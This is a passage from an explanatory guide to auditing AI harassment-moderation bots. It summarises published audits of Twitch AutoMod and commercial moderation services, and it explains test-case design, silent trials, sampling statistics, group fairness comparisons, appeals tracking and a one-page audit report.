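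The company gives Martin a final written warning, stops him from managing people and returns Ana to the project. The investigator calls her again after two weeks and after three months, and asks specifically whether colleagues have been leaving her out of meetings or messages.

Suppose instead that Ana says on the phone that she and Martin have been close friends for ten years, that the drink was her idea and that she asked to leave the project. This is much better evidence than her laughing face in week 1, because she is speaking privately to someone Martin doesn't control. The investigator should check whether she asked to leave the project, remind her that she can call back, and close the case without a mark on Martin's record. Someone other than Martin should still write her review.

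## Auditing the system

The investigator could determine whether the bot was right about Martin, but one case doesn't show how often it is right about everyone else. To learn that, an owner needs an audit, which is a planned test of how the bot treats known inputs or real messages, with the results broken down by group. The bot's log isn't enough because it lists only the messages the bot flagged, not the harassment it missed.

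### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Shukla and colleagues audited Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up private test channels so that nobody outside the team would see the abuse, and ran three programs in them. One posted messages, another read the chat as a viewer would, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages that AutoMod had held.

The researchers set AutoMod's four discrimination filters to the strictest level and sent over 107,000 comments from four collections:

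| Collection | Contents | Hateful comments caught | Innocent comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | AI-written statements about minorities, with hate mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets, with hate implied | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

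On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and innocent comments at the same rate, so it did no better than chance. The overall 22% is an average for this mix, and the figure could be higher or lower in real chat.

Streamers gain little by choosing a stricter AutoMod level. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving from the lowest active level to the highest raised the share caught from 5.3% to 6.4%. The researchers then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod caught all 110, which suggests that it relies heavily on slurs. Small changes to the spelling of sensitive words also let many messages through.

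Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the sender clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test AutoMod against that rule, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Every sentence contained a phrase that was likely to set off a filter, so these aren't false-positive rates for ordinary chat. A moderator who was watching could also approve the held messages.

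Some messages reached neither the viewer program nor the list of held messages. Most contained certain slurs, so Twitch had probably blocked them before AutoMod processed them. The researchers could identify these messages because they had logged everything they sent, which any auditor should do.

### Limits of the Twitch audit

The audit covered hatred directed at groups. It didn't test AutoMod's bullying setting, which would matter most to Kit, or the newer Smart Detection feature. All the comments were in English, and nearly all the tests treated each message separately.

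Some of the labels are also doubtful. In SBIC, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. If AutoMod flagged a post that most but not all annotators had found offensive, they counted it as a false positive. For ToxiGen, the researchers chose comments based on the prompts that had produced them and a classifier's scores, without having people check them all.

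The results describe AutoMod as it was in January 2025. Since then, Twitch has finished introducing prompts that ask chatters to reconsider a harmful message, according to Digital Policy Alert. Gülen (2024), in *Sending sass?*, reported the start of a trial of these prompts in August 2024. The prompts may reduce abuse, but they don't make AutoMod better at recognising it. Twitch doesn't seem to have announced a new model for AutoMod, though it could have retrained the old one without saying so.

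Anyone repeating the audit would need to change the software. Twitch's *About the Announcements category* lists a shutdown timeline for PubSub, the service that notified the researchers of messages AutoMod had held. Its replacement, EventSub, sends similar notices.

### The audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services that companies can connect to their own sites. They sent about five million queries in 2024, and their main tests gave consistent results when they repeated them that summer. One of their four collections was SBIC, which allows a rough comparison with AutoMod:

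| | Hateful posts missed | Innocent posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch AutoMod | 81% | 9% |
| Perspective | 55% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 53% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 42% | 32% |
| Amazon | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 22% | 50% |

The two teams used different samples of SBIC, so small differences between their results mean little. But OpenAI's service caught more than twice as much hate as AutoMod while flagging about the same share of innocent posts. Google's service missed the least hate, but only because it flagged so many posts of every kind. In ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

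Hartmann and colleagues also got a score for every text they sent. The Twitch researchers learned which words and category had led AutoMod to hold a message, but nothing similar about the messages it let through. The scores help explain some of the services' errors. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but it would score a random hateful statement above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements. For Google's service, the figure was only 65%, so changing its threshold would have helped less.

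Both teams found that the systems missed implied hate and flagged harmless messages about minorities, so AutoMod's failures are less likely to be specific to one company's software. But the tests are more than a year old, and neither team tested the systems on harassment in real conversations, so a server owner still has to test their own bot.

### Writing down the rule

The owner should first write down the rule the bot is supposed to apply, because otherwise nobody can say which verdicts are mistakes. On Kit's server, the rule could be "After a member asks for teasing to stop, flag further mockery of that member, even if it is polite."

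The owner should also record the model, the prompt, the threshold and how many earlier messages the bot receives, because changing any of these creates a different system.

It helps to decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. For example, the owner might refuse to let the bot remove messages if it flags more than 1% of innocent ones, or if one group's false-positive rate is twice another's. Someone who has spent a month building a bot will be tempted to choose these limits after seeing how it performs.

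### Building contrasting test cases

The best-known model for such tests is HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It contains short hateful and harmless messages that look alike. Sabadin and colleagues show that the same swear word appears in "That's a great fucking idea" and in a hostile question about women. Other harmless messages quote hate to condemn it, deny a hateful statement or use a reclaimed slur.

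HateCheck groups its items by type, so it can show where a model goes wrong. The four models in the original test handled friendly swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. An overall score would have hidden this difference. Sabadin and colleagues found similar trouble in a newer system, a small version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, which flagged about 65% of messages that condemned hate.

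An owner shouldn't use HateCheck unchanged to test for harassment. It labels abuse aimed at someone outside a protected group as non-hateful, so a bot that correctly flagged an insult to Kit would lose a point. But the owner can copy the method:

| Leave | Flag | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete that car setup, it's cursed" | "Delete your account, you're cursed" | Criticising a thing or attacking a person |
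| "Omar told me to go and cry about it. Can a moderator look?" | "Go and cry about it", sent to Kit after he asks for peace | Reporting abuse or sending it |
| "I'll destroy you on Saturday", before a race | "I know which bus you catch on Saturday", from a stranger | A boast or a veiled threat |

Twenty pairs of each kind would be a reasonable start. A pair should count as passed only if the bot gets both messages right. Otherwise, a bot that flagged everything would score 50% without being able to tell any of the pairs apart.

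### Adding matched messages in different dialects

Next, the owner adds pairs of messages that mean the same thing in different dialects, such as "None of you are ever going to catch me" and "Y'all ain't never gonna catch me". People who speak the dialect should write or check these, since a caricature wouldn't show how the bot treats real members.

Suppose the owner tests 300 harmless pairs. The bot flags only the dialect version in 18 pairs and only the standard version in 6, and treats both versions alike in the other 276. If dialect made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The owner therefore has fairly good evidence of a bias, even though the bot treated most pairs alike.

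The owner also needs pairs that contain harassment, to check that the bot protects speakers of the dialect equally well.

Hartmann and colleagues used a similar method to test how the names of groups affect services' scores. They wrote neutral sentences and changed only the word for the group, so the rest of the text couldn't explain a difference in the scores. An owner can do the same with "my gay cousin" and "my straight cousin".

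### Replaying whole conversations

Testing the bot on single messages can't show whether it understands a conversation. The owner should feed it old conversations in order, keeping the original times and reply links but replacing each member's name with a consistent false one. For Kit's evening, the bot should stay silent at message 2, respond to message 6, and not punish Kit for message 10.

The owner can then remove message 5, in which Kit asks his friends to stop, and run the conversation again. The bot should now rate message 6 as less concerning. If the score doesn't change, the bot is probably ignoring Kit's request, even if its explanation mentions a request.

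This is a better test of context than the one in the Twitch audit. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful posts, and it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 innocent posts, so they concluded that it doesn't use the surrounding conversation. That is probably right, but the innocent posts had nothing to do with the hateful ones, so even a bot that used context perfectly would have made the same decisions with or without them.

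Context seems to help AI moderators on Twitch. USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023) reports that giving models the right contextual information improved their moderation performance by 35%. The researchers had first identified which information helped human moderators most.

The collection of replayed chats should include many in which nothing went wrong. If every replay ends in harassment, a bot that flags any long conversation will score very well.

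### Running the bot silently

Members will always write things the owner didn't think to test, so the next step is a silent trial, in which the bot reads live messages and records what it would have done but doesn't act. Moderators work as usual without seeing the bot's decisions, which might influence their own. Two weeks is long enough to include two weekends, when a gaming server is probably busiest.

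A silent trial lets the owner count the bot's mistakes at the server's real base rate of harassment without punishing anyone. During the trial, the bot should still send credible threats to a moderator at once. The owner should also tell members that software is reading the channel.

On Twitch, a developer can send copies of messages to a service that reports whether AutoMod would allow them. In the discussion of Twitch's *Upcoming changes to the “Check AutoMod Status” API endpoint*, one developer described keeping a separate channel with its own AutoMod settings just for these checks. A streamer could test stricter settings this way without affecting viewers. Twitch limits how many checks a program can make, so in a busy chat the streamer might have to check a random sample of messages.

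The trial can't show how people would react to the bot. If the bot had removed message 7, Nora might never have posted message 8. Counting both messages as separate successes would exaggerate what the bot could have prevented, so the owner should also count incidents. Kit's evening is one incident, and the main question is how early the bot would have responded.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged messages

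People now have to check some of the bot's verdicts. Flagged messages are the easy ones to check. On the invented server, the bot flags 244 of 10,000 messages a day, so moderators could label all of them or a random sample. If 54 of 300 sampled flagged messages are harassment, the bot's estimated precision is 18%, and the true figure is probably between 14% and 23%.

Missed harassment is much harder to find. The same bot leaves 9,756 messages unflagged each day, and only 5 are harassment. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about one:

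2,000 × 5 ÷ 9,756 ≈ 1.02

A sample of 2,000 messages has a 32% chance of containing none of the harassment the bot missed. A moderator could spend hours reading it and wrongly conclude that the bot misses nothing.

Sampling more heavily from messages with higher scores should help. Suppose 3 of the 5 missed messages are among the 500 that scored just below the threshold. If moderators read all 500, plus 500 chosen at random from the other 9,256, they would find about 3.1 missed messages on average. That is three times as many as before, while reading half as many messages.

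Auditors can't just add up the results, because each message in the random part stands for about 18.5 others. Suppose they find 3 missed messages near the threshold and none in the random part. If the bot correctly flagged 45 messages that day, its recall looks like 45 out of 48, or 94%. But finding no missed messages in a random 500 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.6% (a rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked). The bot could therefore have missed up to 55 more messages, and its recall could be as low as 44%.

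The owner can narrow the range by having moderators read more messages over several weeks. If they read 3,000 low-scoring messages and still find no harassment, the likely maximum falls to about 9 missed messages a day, and recall is probably at least 79%.

A weak bot would probably give message 9 a low score, so the owner also needs to look for missed harassment in other ways. Moderators can read what people posted after a request to stop, and anything that members reported. These searches help find new kinds of mistake, but the owner should keep the results separate from the random sample, because including them would make harassment look far more common than it is.

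### Having community members label the messages

The people who label the sample should include members of the groups whose speech the bot might misclassify. At least three people should label each message, after reading the conversation around it. They shouldn't see the bot's score or know whether it flagged the message, and nobody should label messages from an argument they took part in.

People can disagree about even carefully written test cases. Sabadin and colleagues report that annotators for the French version of HateCheck labelled as hateful 55% of the items in one set that was supposed to be harmless. If the people checking a bot disagree that much with the test's expected labels, the owner should review those labels before blaming the bot.

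The audit report should include disagreements over which messages are harassment. If two of three people call a message harassment, the owner can count it as harassment in the main results and then recalculate without the disputed messages. A large change would mean that the bot's apparent accuracy depends on whose view the owner accepts.

Labellers should also mark how serious each case is. BSR's *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2023), which Twitch helped to produce, judges the severity of harm by how many people it affects, how serious it is for them and how far anyone can put it right. By that standard, missing a threat to post Kit's address is worse than missing ten jokes about his driving, though the threat counts as only one missed message when recall is calculated.

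### Comparing groups

Suppose the bot flags 2% of innocent messages in standard English and 4% in a dialect. With only 200 innocent messages from each group, the owner would expect 4 false positives in standard English and 8 in the dialect. The likely ranges for the true rates would be 0.8% to 5.0% and 2.0% to 7.7%, which overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

The number of messages needed from each group is approximately:

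n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. The number 7.85 reflects two common choices. The test has 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. It also has a 5% significance level, so it would report a difference one time in 20 if there were none. With rates of 2% and 4%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

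The owner therefore needs about 1,140 innocent messages from each group. At ten seconds a message, one person could label both groups in a little over six hours. If three people each labelled every message, the work would take about 19 hours in total.

The formula assumes that each message is independent. If two people wrote most of the 1,140 messages in the dialect, the audit would mainly measure how the bot treats those two people. The owner should limit how many messages come from any one member and include as many members as possible.

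Differences in recall are harder to measure on a live server. Telling 90% recall from 75% takes about 97 harassing messages per group. If 0.5% of messages are harassing, the owner would have to search about 19,400 messages from each group to find that many. A small server may need to use test cases for this comparison.

Comparing many groups creates another problem, because one will always come last. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each. On average, chance alone produced a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. With 400 cases each, the gap was still 4.6 points.

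To check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the owner can randomly shuffle the results among the groups, keeping each group the same size, and measure the gap again. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often a gap as large as the real one appears by chance. The report should also give the number of messages and the likely range for each group. Sabadin and colleagues recommend calculating the range with the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small percentages. The ranges above use this formula.

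### Timing, appeals and the people targeted

A bot can recognise harassment correctly but respond too late, so the owner should measure the time from the first harassing message to the bot's response, and then to a human moderator's response. Measuring from the bot's alert would leave out any delay before the alert. On Twitch, a program can record when AutoMod holds a message and when a moderator approves or rejects it.

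Along with the median wait, the owner should report the slowest tenth of cases and any that nobody answered. If nine people get help in two minutes and the tenth waits nine hours, the median is still two minutes.

Companies' own figures on speed need similar care. According to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*, most platforms reviewed a majority of reports within 24 hours. A response the next day comes too late to help someone streaming live. Many of the cases were also disputed or classed as errors, partly because the organisations checking the platforms had misused the reporting channels.

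Totals of notices and actions can't replace an audit. Digital Policy Alert reports that Twitch received 470,558 notices about hate speech in 2025 and took 45,368 actions under its own rules, or about one action for every ten notices. We can't tell from these totals whether most of the notices were mistaken, many people reported the same messages, or Twitch missed a lot of hate.

The owner should record how many people appealed, how many won and how long they waited. Unity, which makes software for games, reversed its decision in 97 of 615 appeals, or 16%, according to its report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Like the EU-wide figures, this isn't an overall error rate, because people appealed only a tiny share of the roughly 2.6 million moderation actions Unity reported. A rise in successful appeals could mean that the bot has got worse or that more people have found the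 appeal button, so the owner should compare the figure with results from the random sample of flagged messages.

None of these numbers shows whether the bot helped Kit. A few days after an incident, a moderator could privately ask him:

- Did anyone respond soon enough to make a difference?
- Did the bot do anything that made it worse?
- Has the harassment continued, here or somewhere else?
- Would you report it again?

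Anyone surveyed should be free to ignore the questions. The owner should also try to reach people who have left the server, perhaps through a short form in the message confirming their departure. A survey of only current members will leave out the people the bot failed most badly.

### Repeating the audit

Every change to the model, prompt or threshold needs another round of tests. The owner can run the fixed test cases and replays within minutes, then do a short silent trial if the results look good. A larger change, such as giving the bot power to remove messages, justifies the full audit.

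The owner should compare old and new verdicts message by message. Suppose a new prompt corrects 25 mistakes and introduces 20. The overall score improves slightly, but if 15 of the new mistakes involve people reporting abuse, the owner should probably keep the old prompt.

A company may also change its model without telling anyone, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. An owner who relies on an outside service should therefore rerun a small fixed test every month, even if nothing has changed on the server. Running each item several times is worthwhile, since a language model can give different answers to the same message.

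Test cases become less useful with reuse. After an owner has adjusted a prompt ten times to pass the same 200 messages, a good score is weak evidence that it will handle new ones well. Some cases should stay hidden from whoever writes the prompt, and the owner should add fresh ones from recent incidents, because members invent new insults that last year's test won't contain.

### A one-page audit report

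An owner can publish the results on one page, without quoting members or revealing the hidden test cases. The entries below are invented and show the level of detail to aim for:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model name and version, prompt 7, alert threshold 0.6, reads the last 30 messages |
| Rule | Flag further mockery of a member who has asked for it to stop |
| Limits set in advance | No automatic removal if the bot flags over 1% of innocent messages, or twice as many in one group as in another |
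| Test cases | Passed 84 of 100 contrasting pairs; did worst on people reporting abuse |
| Replays | Responded to 17 of 20 past incidents, and needlessly to 3 of 40 quiet evenings |
| Silent trial | 14 days, about 140,000 messages, members told in advance |
| Labels | Six members, three per message, scores hidden; they disagreed on 11% |
| Precision | 54 of 300 flagged messages, 18% (likely range 14% to 23%) |
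| Recall | Likely range 79% to 94%; no harassment in 3,000 low-scoring messages |
| False positives, standard English | 23 of 1,140, 2.0% (1.3% to 3.0%) |
| False positives, dialect | 46 of 1,140, 4.0% (3.0% to 5.3%) |
| Missed harassment by group | Too few live cases to compare; test cases showed no clear gap |
| Most serious mistake | Missed a veiled threat, which a member reported 40 minutes later |
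| Timing | Alerts in 4 seconds; a moderator answered half within 12 minutes and nine in ten within 5 hours |
| Appeals against the current bot | 3 of 8 succeeded; longest wait 19 hours |
| Targets' experience | 5 of 9 replied; 3 said help came in time |
| Not tested | Voice chat, images, languages other than English |
| Decision | Alerts only; no removals or strikes without a moderator |
| Next audit | After any change to the model or prompt, and in three months at the latest |
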